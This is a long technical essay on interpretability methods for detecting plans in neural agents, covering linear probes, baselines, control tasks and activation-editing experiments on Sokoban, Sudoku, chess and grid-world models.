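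A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong classes. The Sokoban labels use fixed directions such as UP and LEFT. If an agent instead encoded a push relative to something else, for example as towards or away from the nearest target, a linear probe for UP and LEFT could decode its plan poorly even if the plan were clear.

### Sudoku: rows and blocks instead of squares

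Even the square can be the wrong unit to probe, as in one Sudoku transformer with eight layers and vectors of length 576. It learned to predict the next step in the written record of a solver that fills in digits, guesses and backtracks, and it gets 97.5% of puzzles completely right. Each step in the record is a single token, such as "row 3, column 5 is 9", so no token represents a square independently of its digit. The researcher who trained the model read the residual stream at the marker that ends the list of given digits. This marker appears in every record, and the model has received the whole starting position by then.

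Each of the 729 combinations of 81 squares and nine digits has its own linear probe. Probes for the digit in a filled square reached an average AUROC of 0.983, though perfect scores would not have been surprising, because the given digits appear in the text immediately before the marker. Probes for whether a digit could still legally go in an empty square did score perfectly in the middle layers, as did 243 probes for whether a row, column or block already contained a digit.

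We would expect this pattern if the model stores only which digits each row, column and block contains. A digit can go in an empty square exactly when it is missing from the square's row, column and block. A linear probe can test this by scoring each of the three as 1 if the digit is present and 0 if not, then checking whether the sum is zero. The same facts don't determine what a filled square contains. For example, if there are 5s at row 1, column 5, at row 5, column 1 and at row 2, column 2, then the top left square's row, column and block all contain a 5, but the square itself does not.

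The probes' weights fit this explanation. For a given digit, the researcher measured the cosine similarity between the probe vectors of different squares, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In one example it was 0.29 for two squares that shared only a row, 0.36 for two that shared only a block, and 0.68 for two that shared a block and also a row or column. The 0.68 is close to the sum of the other two figures, as we would expect if each square's vector is the sum of a row part, a column part and a block part.

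For Sokoban, this suggests trying labels for larger units, such as a corridor or a box's whole route, before concluding that a transformer has no plan.

### A language model in a grid world

Researchers have also probed GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, as it moved towards a goal through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the full grid as text, with one token per square. The researchers read the markers that open the model's turn rather than the squares' own tokens, once before the model reasoned about its next move and once after.

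Their probe took these activations and a square's coordinates as input and classified the square as empty, a wall, the goal, the agent or outside the grid. A probe with a hidden layer was correct about 70% of the time, and a linear one about 39%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model might represent the grid non-linearly. But if the linear probe also received the coordinates as extra inputs, it could not have produced a map that changes with the agent's position, whatever the activations contained. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

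The better probe found the agent's square in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of grid, and the goal in 83% to 99%. It also marked many squares that contained neither, mostly close to the right one, and it rarely detected walls. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The information in a language model's activations evidently depends a lot on the token, even within one decision.

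Plans showed a similar change. Another probe, itself a small transformer, predicted the next ten actions from the same activations. With activations from before reasoning, it got the first action right 40% of the time and all of the first four right 13% of the time. With activations from after reasoning, it did so 54% and 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing a longer plan to representing the immediate choice.

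They also compared the agent's mistakes with the decoded maps and found that 58% of the wrong moves would have been optimal if the map had been correct. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because walking into a wall can look like the best move on a map where that wall is missing. The comparison doesn't show whether the wall was missing from the model's activations or the probe failed to find it.

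### Subgoals in a model of expert behaviour

A label can also cover a stretch of time instead of a place. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded expert agents that visited coloured squares on a grid in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the experts' next action and observation. The recordings had no labels showing which colours an expert was heading for.

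The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the current subgoal from the residual stream at each time step. As the model received more of an expert's moves, the probes gave the right subgoal a higher probability. The predictions improved up to layer 4 and remained good until the last layer.

This label has one value per step, so it doesn't matter that tokens don't correspond to squares. It is much coarser than the Sokoban labels because it gives the destination but not the route. The model may be inferring the subgoal from the expert's path so far, in which case the subgoal is as much a conclusion about past moves as a plan for future ones. When the model chooses the actions itself, inference and planning are hard to separate.

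### Choosing the layer and module

In the examples above, the best reading usually came from a layer before the final one. To study where to read, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They probed eight places in every layer, including the outputs of attention, the normalisation steps and the inside of the small feed-forward network.

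For vision models, the best place to probe was inside the small network, after its non-linearity, in 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. The residual stream was best in 5.9%. Always probing after the non-linearity in the last layer, instead of probing the final residual stream, raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model family. For language models, a good fixed choice was the normalised input to the small network at about 60% of the model's depth.

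These results may not carry over to game agents. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over tokens and classified whole images and texts, so they did not test how well a vector describes one square. The vectors inside the small network are also usually longer than those in the residual stream, which gives the probe more weights. Later layers never receive these inner vectors directly, so the residual stream is still the better place to find out what plan information is available to the rest of the network, even if a probe scores slightly higher elsewhere.

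Which module to read can still matter within a single layer. Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's own output layers to activations from earlier in the network. This method, called the logit lens, shows what move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 63.4% of the puzzles where the network drops the solution, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and the small network that follows attention then ranked another move first. Reading only complete layers would not show which of the two steps was responsible.

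If a researcher probes eight places in each of a model's 15 layers, the best of the 120 scores will be too high by luck alone. The researcher should choose the place on one set of levels and report its score on another.

### Transformers trained by reward

Most of these models did not learn from reward, which limits what they can say about planning in reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Role of reward |
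|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | Match how often a tree search with an earlier version visited each move | Indirect, since the search uses predicted game results |
| Othello-GPT | Predict the next move in game records | None |
| Sudoku transformer | Predict the next step of a solver | None |
| Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer | Predict experts' actions and observations | None |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Predict text, then reinforcement learning on other tasks | None from these grids |
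| Tan and colleagues' agent | Imitate successful moves, then reinforcement learning on the game | Direct |

Training a model to predict a planner's moves strongly favors representing the planner's goals. Leela's network was trained to match the results of a look-ahead search, so its own look-ahead could be a compressed copy of that search. Neither case shows that reward alone would produce a plan in a transformer, although it did in the DRC and ResNet agents.

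Tan and colleagues studied the agent that comes closest to that test, but they did not look for plans. They used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then matched the features to concepts. Features for the chosen bucket were active during every decision that involved it. This doesn't show foresight, because the agent was choosing the bucket during those decisions.

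A limited search found no study that probes a reward-trained transformer in Sokoban using the agent approach and box push labels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a consensus that one architecture plans in Sokoban, and the literature has concentrated on it. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tests multimodal language models on Sokoban, but its "probes" are questions to the model, for example about the row and column of a marked square, so they measure the model's answers rather than its activations.

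The missing experiment would be straightforward. It would use a transformer with one token per square and attention in both directions. The transformer would take only the current board as input, so it would be stateless, like the ResNet agent. With vectors of length 256, a probe on each square's own token would have 1,280 weights for the five direction classes, eight times as many as a 1x1 probe on the DRC agent. Researchers could train such a probe after every layer on Bush and colleagues' labels, and also run the comparison between tokens. The results would show whether a transformer also works out the box routes before the agent's own path, and whether it keeps them on the squares they belong to.

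## Train the probe and rule out that it does the work itself

A probe can score well because the agent's activations contain the answer in a simple form, or because the probe has learned to compute the answer from other information. Good training practice removes some accidental causes of a high score, and researchers rule out the rest by comparing the probe with predictors that have no access to what the agent learned.

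### Fitting the probe

After recording and labelling the games, the researcher divides the levels into three groups: one for fitting the probe, one for choosing settings such as the layer, and one for the final score. Ideally, the levels in the last group are also new to the agent, as in Bush and colleagues' study. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) probed small transformers that continue number sequences, but the test data could include sequences the transformer had trained on. The scores therefore don't show how well the probe would read sequences that are new to the transformer.

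A common choice of linear probe is a regularised logistic regression. With N labelled squares, the fit minimises

−(1/N) Σ_n log p(y_n) + λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

where p(y_n) is the probability that the probe gives to the right class for square n. The second term penalises large weights, so the probe relies less on chance patterns in the training games. The researcher picks λ on the second group of levels. Bush and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001, which has a similar effect, and went through the data ten times in batches of 16. Although NEVER was by far the most common label, their probes missed real pushes about as often as they predicted pushes that never came, so the imbalance did not bias them towards NEVER.

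The penalty treats all weights alike, so the result depends on the scale of each channel. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled each channel's activations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They computed the means and standard deviations from the training data only, so that no information about the test data leaked into the fit. Dividing each of the probe's weights by its channel's standard deviation converts it to the agent's own units.

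### Seeds and levels

With the penalty, a linear probe has a single best solution, so different starting weights should lead to nearly the same probe. Across five seeds, the F1 scores of Bush and colleagues' cell-state probes had a standard deviation of at most 0.0015 in any class. A probe with a hidden layer can end up in many different solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results varied a lot with the starting weights, especially for nonlinear probes, so the researchers trained many probes and chose among them. This is legitimate if the choice doesn't use the test data.

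Small error bars over seeds show that refitting the probe on the same games would give about the same score, but not how much the score would change with other levels. Bush and colleagues' test set has 25,700 steps, or about 1.6 million squares, from only 1,000 levels. Squares on one board often belong to the same planned route, and neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Treating every square as independent could therefore make the standard error too small by a factor of up to about 40, the square root of the average number of labelled squares per level.

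Resampling whole levels avoids this. The researcher draws 1,000 levels at random from the 1,000 test levels, with repeats allowed, computes macro F1 on all their squares together, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used this method in an experiment that changed a language model's activations to make it produce a different rhyme. The experiment took 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts. The rhyme switched in 63% of samples, with an interval from 48% to 78%. Treating the 100 samples as independent would have given roughly 54% to 72%.

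To compare a probe with a baseline, the researcher should score both on the same resampled levels, because a hard level tends to lower both scores. This requires keeping the results for each level. Ma and Rui didn't record which predictions were right in their probing experiments, so they had to use wider, approximate intervals for the differences. None of these intervals covers the variation between agents, which the researcher can measure only by training several agents.

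### What the observation already determines

Suppose a stateless agent always takes its most probable action. Sokoban has no chance events, so the current board determines the action, the action determines the next board, and so on to the end of the episode. Every direction label is then a function of the current observation:

y = F(o)

The only exception is the time limit, which can end an episode early and isn't visible on the board. A stateless agent's activations are also a function of the observation, so a probe can't extract any information from them that the observation lacks.

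The same is true of language models. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that a model's vectors for a sentence can't provide more information about, say, the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. They concluded that in a certain sense probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

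A probe on a stateless agent measures how explicit the information has become. The board determines where the agent will push each box, but the raw observation lists only walls, boxes and targets. Working out the pushes from it takes calculation, just as it takes calculation to get the prime factors 43 and 47 from 2,021. If a linear probe can read the push from the activations at one square, the network has already done most of the calculation.

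Chen and colleagues' transformers, for example, process number sequences that each follow one of two rules. Under one rule, the next number is the sum of the last two. Under the other, it is twice the last number plus three times the one before. Both rules use arithmetic modulo 127, so values wrap around to 0 after 126. Three numbers are enough to identify the rule in over 99% of sequences. Yet linear probes on the first layer stayed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.49, while probes inside the second layer's feed-forward network reached at least 0.996. The second layer made information about the rule that was already in the input linearly readable.

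For an agent with carried state, the label depends on two things:

y_t = F(o_t, s_{t−1})

The thinking-time experiments showed that an agent can act differently from the same board if it arrives with a different internal state. A probe on such an agent can find information that the current observation lacks, such as which of two equally good routes the agent has chosen.

This extra information still comes from the boards the agent has received. Each episode starts with the same blank state, so the first board determines everything that follows. At the first step, the label depends only on the board.

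### How much the state adds

Pimentel and colleagues provide a way to measure what the state adds. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | X) is what remains once we know X. They compare a representation with a stripped-down version of it and call the difference in remaining uncertainty the gain. For a Sokoban agent, we can compare the board and state together with the board alone:

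gain = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, S)

The gain is the information about the future that an agent's carried state adds to what the current board provides, so it is zero for a stateless agent.

Pimentel and colleagues compared the vectors of BERT, a language model that uses the rest of the sentence, with the identity of the word alone. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, since most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur. For grammatical relations between words, BERT added at most 12%.

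Nobody can compute these entropies exactly, so a researcher has to train two strong predictors, one given only the board and one given both the board and the state, and compare their losses. The estimated gain can be negative if the second predictor fits less well.

### Baselines that receive the observation

The simplest baseline is the same probe trained on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues' observation probes did far worse than their cell-state probes, even with patches of 7 × 7 squares, so a small linear classifier evidently can't work out the plan from the nearby squares.

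However, the activations at one square can depend on the entire board, while the largest observation probe covers 49 squares. Some of the difference in score may therefore come from information that any network would have brought in from farther away.

A linear probe on a 15 × 15 patch covers the whole 8 × 8 board from any position and has 7,875 weights. But it can only add up evidence from separate squares, so it can't represent a condition such as "this box can move right unless there is a wall behind it and another box below". A stronger baseline is a convolutional network trained from scratch to predict the labels from the board, with as many layers as the agent runs before the activations that the probe reads.

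For a stateless agent, the board determines the labels, so a large enough network with enough data should eventually predict them perfectly. It therefore does not count against the agent if this network scores as well as the probe. How much computation the baseline needs is more informative. If a 160-weight probe on the activations does as well as a nine-layer network on the board, the agent has already done about nine layers' worth of the computation needed to predict the label. Training baselines of several depths shows this better than training one.

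For an agent with carried state, the baseline may never match the probe, because the current board doesn't fully determine the labels. It may also fall short because it has much less training data than the agent had. A researcher can check this by recording more games until the baseline stops improving. Giving the baseline the earlier boards as well would show whether the rest of the difference comes from the agent's history.

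### An untrained copy of the agent

Even with random weights, a convolutional network mixes information from neighbouring squares into each vector, and a probe may use that mixture. To measure this, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the agent with random weights. The copy should receive the trained agent's observations in the same order, so that a recurrent copy also builds up a state, and its probe should predict the trained agent's labels. If the copy played its own games, its moves would produce different labels.

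This baseline can be strong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an early language model. Linear probes for parts of speech were 97.2% accurate on its first layer and 96.6% on its second. On an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors, they were 96.3% accurate. Judged by these accuracies alone, training the recurrent layers seems to have contributed almost nothing. In chess, by contrast, the probe did far worse on the random copy of Leela's network than on the trained one.

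If the probe is clearly more accurate on the trained network than on the random copy, training made the label easier to read. But this does not show that training created a plan, because the trained network might only have learned features, such as which squares are dead ends, that the probe can use to predict the plan.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task tests how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

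selectivity = real accuracy − control accuracy

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise nearly all the random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help consistently.

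For Sokoban, the contents of a square and its eight neighbours could take the place of the word. Each pattern would get a random label, either a direction or NEVER, with the same class frequencies as the real labels. A pattern must keep its label across levels, because if every square in every game got a new random label, there would be nothing to learn and a probe of any size would fail on new levels.

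This control matters less for a 1x1 probe, which has little room to memorise thousands of patterns, than for a probe that reads a whole layer or has a hidden layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and notes that a probe with low selectivity may have used irrelevant features.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations, which can make the word easy or hard to recognise. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random labels, but the same kind of linear probe reached a control accuracy of 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy depended heavily on the representation for all three probing methods it compared. One of those methods would have ranked last by selectivity, although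 the paper's other tests favoured it. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful or that the layer keeps the input in an easily recognisable form.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to count them is to train the probe on a small part of the data, count the bits it needs to encode the labels in the next part, add that part to the training data, and repeat. The total is small if the label is explicit in the activations, because the probe can learn it from few examples, and much larger if the probe has to memorise. According to the paper, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the size of the probe.

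### Cases where no plan should appear

Another check is to apply the same method where planning would not help. Ma and Rui did this before they probed rhyming couplets, by training linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token that a language model would produce several positions later. Accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better. The couplet result therefore cannot be explained by probes always being able to predict the token eight positions ahead.

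The couplet results could still have simpler explanations. The last word of the first line is already a strong clue to the last word of the second, because the two must rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the activations at the line break may just contain a copy of the first word's sound, and that their synthetic couplets may have biases that help the probe. A baseline that predicts the second rhyme word from the first one alone would be a closer comparison.

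In Sokoban, researchers could use levels where each box is next to its target and needs one obvious push. A 3x3 probe on the observation should predict most of these pushes, so a probe on the activations should do only slightly better. If it still did much better, the difference would probably reflect something other than long-range planning.

### How large should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that are too limited to learn the task themselves. If the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn to predict any label that the input determines, so its success shows little about the agent.

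Hewitt and Liang also found errors that suggest how this happens. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, while the linear probe usually labelled it correctly as part of a singular name. They suspect that the larger probe combined two separate features, "looks plural" and "is a name", into a category that the network had not assigned to the word.

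Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that, to measure how much information the activations contain about a label, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is. A probe's loss gives an upper limit on the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer.

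Linear probes can also miss information that a network uses. One of Chen and colleagues' single-layer transformers continued sequences correctly under both rules in at least 99.5% of test cases, but linear probes on its layer could not identify which rule applied. The layer may encode the rule nonlinearly, or the model may predict the next number without separating the two rules.

The two policies suit different questions. A large probe is better for testing whether a recurrent agent's state contains anything about the future that the board lacks, since a weak one would underestimate the information. The probe has to be small when the question is how much of the plan a stateless agent has worked out by a given layer, because a probe of unlimited size could compute the same answer from the first layer or from the raw board. What counts as "explicit" therefore depends partly on the probe's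 size, and a score is hard to interpret without it. I would report a linear probe and one or two larger ones, each with its own controls. If the larger probe gains much more on the agent's activations than on the untrained copy's, the agent probably encodes the information nonlinearly.

### Two agents with the same score

The scores in this table are invented. Both agents are stateless, and a 1x1 probe reaches the same macro F1 on each.

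| Invented macro F1 scores | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1x1 probe on the trained agent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1x1 probe on the observation | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1x1 probe on an untrained copy | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional network on the whole board | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 1x1 probe on random labels | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gain over the untrained copy | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Gain over the convolutional network | 0.35 | 0.04 |

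Both probes score close to a constant guess on random labels, so neither is memorising patterns. If the 1x1 observation probe were the only baseline, both agents would seem to have highly explicit plans, with gains of 0.65 and 0.60.

The other controls give different results for the two agents. For agent A, the probe scores far higher than either random features or a network with access to the whole board, so training has evidently made the labels much easier to read. For agent B, random features score nearly as well as the probe. This could happen if B's levels were so open that most boxes went straight to the nearest target, because a little information about the surroundings would then predict nearly every push. If the confidence interval for B's gain of 0.04 ran from −0.01 to 0.09, the probe might have no advantage over the convolutional network.

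Agent B may still plan as well as agent A, but its labels are too easy for the probe to show this. The researcher could test both agents on the same set of levels with long detours, where the whole-board network does poorly, and compare the gains.

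## Test whether the agent uses what the probe reads

A Sokoban agent has two outputs, a choice of action and an estimate v of its future reward. Training uses v, but the agent does not use it to choose moves during a game. Since every step reduces the reward, an agent might keep a map of its future path only to estimate how many steps remain. A probe could read this map accurately even though erasing it would not change the agent's moves.

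This is a realistic worry. Taufeeque et al. (2024) trained a linear probe to predict v from the DRC(3,3) agent's activations, averaged over the board. It explained between 95.2% and 99.5% of the variance in v, depending on the layer. They think the probe indirectly counts the squares that the agent will step on. The map may also determine the agent's moves, but only an intervention can show whether it does.

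### Adding a probe's vector

The simplest edit adds the probe's vector w_k for the desired class k to the activations g at one square:

g' = g + α w_k

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The new score is

w_k · g' = w_k · g + α ‖w_k‖²

so the edit raises the score by the same amount whatever it was before. If ‖w_k‖² is 16 and α is 1, a score of 12 becomes 28 and a score of −5 becomes 11. The scores of the other classes usually change as well.

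Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit, the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen target τ:

g' = g + max(0, τ − w_k · g) w_k / ‖w_k‖²

With a target of 20, this adds 8 to the first score and 25 to the second, and does nothing at a square that already scores above 20. They also set the other classes' scores to zero. They report that they needed this method to see effects on hard levels.

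### Steering an agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues tested the simple edit with α = 1 on two sets of 200 levels, each made up of 25 designs in eight orientations. Every level has a short and a long solution. Without edits, the agent takes the short one.

In the first set, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, which the agent can reach by a short path or a long one. The researchers added the agent approach vector for NEVER to every square of the short path at every step of the episode. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped onto that square.

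In the second set, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Here the researchers added the box push vector for NEVER along the short route at every step. They also added the vector for a direction on the box's starting square until the agent pushed the box off it.

An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers repeated everything with five trained probes and with five randomly initialised ones, whose vectors they scaled to a similar length. The table gives the mean success rates and standard deviations in percent.

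| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did better in every comparison, but the random ones varied widely. The largest of five success rates must be at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum, so for the agent routes, the best random probe must have succeeded in at least 59% of the levels in layer 1, 66% in layer 2 and 69% in layer 3.

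A likely reason is that each level has only two routes, so any vector that disrupts the short route may send the agent along the long one, even if the vector has nothing to do with planning. The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing. The five random rates there average 4.1%, so none can be above 20.5%, while the trained vectors reached 80.6%.

Five random probes are too few to show how often a random vector works. Hundreds would give a much better baseline. Levels with three routes would also help, because blocking the short route would leave two others, and the direction vector would have to determine which one the agent takes.

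### Strength, blocking and direction

In further experiments, Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors and added only the direction vectors. Success rates fell, much more for agent routes than for box routes. Steering the agent's own path evidently depends largely on blocking the short path. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own path mainly by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes differently.

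They also varied α and added directions on up to three squares of the long route. A very small α changed too little, and a very large one also lowered the success rate, probably because it pushed the activations outside the network's normal range. Using more squares raised the success rate when α was small but lowered it when α was large.

The decoded plans changed too. After four steps with the edits, a probe on the third layer showed a plan that followed the long route. This evidence is partly circular, because adding a probe's vector to a square automatically changes what the same probe reads there. The arrows on unedited squares are better evidence, because the network produced them itself.

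### Helping the agent solve a level

In the tests so far, the edits make the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also built 200 levels where the edits should make it play better. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and loses the level. The agent makes this mistake in all 200 levels, but solves most of them if it first has to stand still for several steps.

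The researchers tried to replace this thinking time with an edit. One version added an agent approach vector at the corridor entrance, as if the agent already planned to walk in. Another added a box push vector directing the first box out of the way. They repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved that box. Both versions let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, though the effect depended on the layer edited.

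In layer 2, the approach vector worked very well, while the push vector did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the push vector worked much better than the approach vector. The researchers suggest that the network detects the conflict between walking in and blocking the entrance in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, editing the agent's path in layer 2 could still change the box's route, but the same edit in layer 3 would come too late.

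A random disturbance could also stop the agent from making the fatal push, so this test also needs a random baseline. But the agent then has to solve the rest of the level, which makes general damage a less likely explanation.

### Single moves on hard levels

Tests on handcrafted levels don't show whether the agent relies on the same information in ordinary play. So Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations at 24,000 points taken from hard Boxoban levels and checked whether the agent's action changed as intended.

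It did so in 49.3% of cases with the box push probe, but in only 7.1% with the agent direction probe. The box edits tended to fail when the requested push would have made the level unsolvable, for example by trapping a box against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and calculated a best-case rate, counting a success if any of them worked. This rate was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

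The best-case rates don't add much evidence for this explanation. If three independent attempts each succeeded 7.1% of the time, at least one would succeed in 19.8% of cases, close to the 20.7% observed. For boxes, the same calculation gives 87%, slightly more than the observed 82.5%. An agent that rejects bad pushes could produce these figures, but so could edits that fail for unrelated reasons.

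Counting the best of three attempts also makes it easier to mistake disrupting the agent for controlling it. If an edit made the agent move in a random direction, each attempt would match the requested direction a quarter of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts would match 58% of the time. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same size would show how much of a best-case rate comes from chance matches.

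### Editing path channels

Researchers can edit the plan without a probe by changing the path channels, which are single channels that mark future routes. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues did this in the same DRC(3,3) agent at 10,000 steps and again counted a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they tried to induce.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
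| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next-action channels spread over the board | 99.7% |

The probes' best-case rates were lower, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to the probes including channels that are merely correlated. The agent figures (53.2% against 20.7%) support this much better than the box figures (86.3% against 82.5%), where the difference is about as large as the uncertainty. The two studies also used different samples of game states, so the comparison is approximate.

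The agent channels scored lower than the box channels partly because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The researchers did not exclude the steps when it was pushing one.

The highest scores are the least informative about planning because the next-action channels feed almost directly into the output and contain only one move. Changing them is close to choosing the action for the agent. The box channels are more relevant because they also mark pushes many steps ahead. But this test measures only the next action, so it does not show that the agent would follow a whole edited route.

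### Edits in other agents

Bush and colleagues repeated their two-route tests on other DRC agents. In the DRC(1,9) agent, agent-route edits worked very well, and box-route edits worked somewhat less well but still far better than random vectors. In the DRC(9,1) agent, edits generally worked best in the layers where probes were most accurate. But box-route edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. The agent may compute its box routes in layer 6 and only keep a copy in layer 8.

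The mismatch is even larger in the ResNet. Edits to its first layer were very successful on both sets of levels, although probes read the plan more accurately from later layers. The researchers suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first layer and refines it in later ones, so an early change can still affect everything that follows. In the later layers, agent-route edits worked better than box-route edits, which fits the earlier evidence that the ResNet plans the box routes first.

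The layer with the highest probe score is therefore not necessarily the best one to edit, because a late layer can contain a clear plan that the network has finished using.

Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the plan in their own ResNet as causal, but they report only probe scores for that network and no success rate for edits. The evidence that a stateless Sokoban agent uses its plan therefore comes mainly from Bush and colleagues' single ResNet.

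### How long an edit lasts

In a stateless agent, an edit affects later steps only if it changes the agent's move. To steer such an agent along a route, the researcher has to repeat the edit at every step. An edit to a transformer's activations can last longer if the program keeps the cache of earlier tokens, because later tokens then read keys and values computed from the edited activations.

In a DRC agent, the edit can enter the carried state. Later ticks may then preserve it, spread it to other squares or overwrite it. Repeated edits may also add up. If a fraction r of each addition survives until the next step, repeated additions approach a total of

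α w_k / (1 − r)

With r = 0.75, the total is four times a single addition. This could be one reason Bush and colleagues had to multiply their vectors by four in the ResNet, where additions don't accumulate between steps. It can't be the full explanation, since the DRC(9,1) agent carries state and needed the same factor.

Bush and colleagues repeated their edits, so their success rates do not show whether the DRC(3,3) agent remembers an edited plan. Taufeeque and colleagues give two relevant examples from a level with two equally good paths. Their unedited agent went right for three steps, turned back and went left. When they edited the agent's path towards the right on the first step only, it kept to the right-hand path. When they edited it towards the left, the agent kept to the left-hand path.

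The one-square move to the right cannot fully explain this, because the unedited agent moved three squares to the right and still turned back. The edit probably left something in the carried state that kept the agent from turning back.

In the second example, on an almost empty board, the researchers edited the box's route for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing at step five, however, the agent switched to a simpler route. They report that this usually happens when the edited plan is worse than the alternative. One possible cause is that they edited only the current square of the box or agent, so the activations at other squares still contradicted the new plan.

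### Edit once and count the steps

A more systematic test would separate the agent's memory from the effect of its moves on the board. The researcher could do the following:

1. Make two copies of the agent with the same board and carried state, and edit one of them once.
2. Hold the board still for both copies, so that they continue to receive the same observation.
3. At each later step, compare their action probabilities and the plans that a probe decodes.
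4. Repeat this with many random vectors of the same length, and count how many steps pass before the difference is no larger than these vectors usually produce.

If π'(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of action a with and without the edit, a simple measure of the difference is

D = ½ Σ_a |π'(a) − π(a)|

D ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the two copies never choose the same action. In a stateless agent, D may be large at the edited step but must be zero at every later step. In an agent that carries state between steps, any later difference must come from that state, because the boards are the same.

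The researcher can also let the edited copy play normally and force the unedited copy to make the same moves. Both copies then reach every board by the same route, and the researcher compares the moves they would choose next. This shows whether the edit still affects the agent's choices once it is carrying out the plan.

To measure memory, the levels should offer equally good routes. If one route is worse, an edit may disappear quickly because the agent replaced a bad plan, not because it forgot the plan.

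The timing of the edit also matters. If the researcher changes a ConvLSTM's cell state c after the last tick has produced the output h, the edit can't affect the current action, and its effect first appears one step later.

### Activation patching in chess

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the same network produced for a different input. For example, swapping the carried state between two Sokoban episodes patches the whole state at once. Researchers often patch a single layer and position to find where important information is.

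Jenner and colleagues tested this in Leela's network, where probes could predict where the player's move after next would land. For each puzzle, they ran the network on a corrupted version of the position. They then ran it on the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted version. If the replaced activations held information that the network needed, the right move should become less likely.

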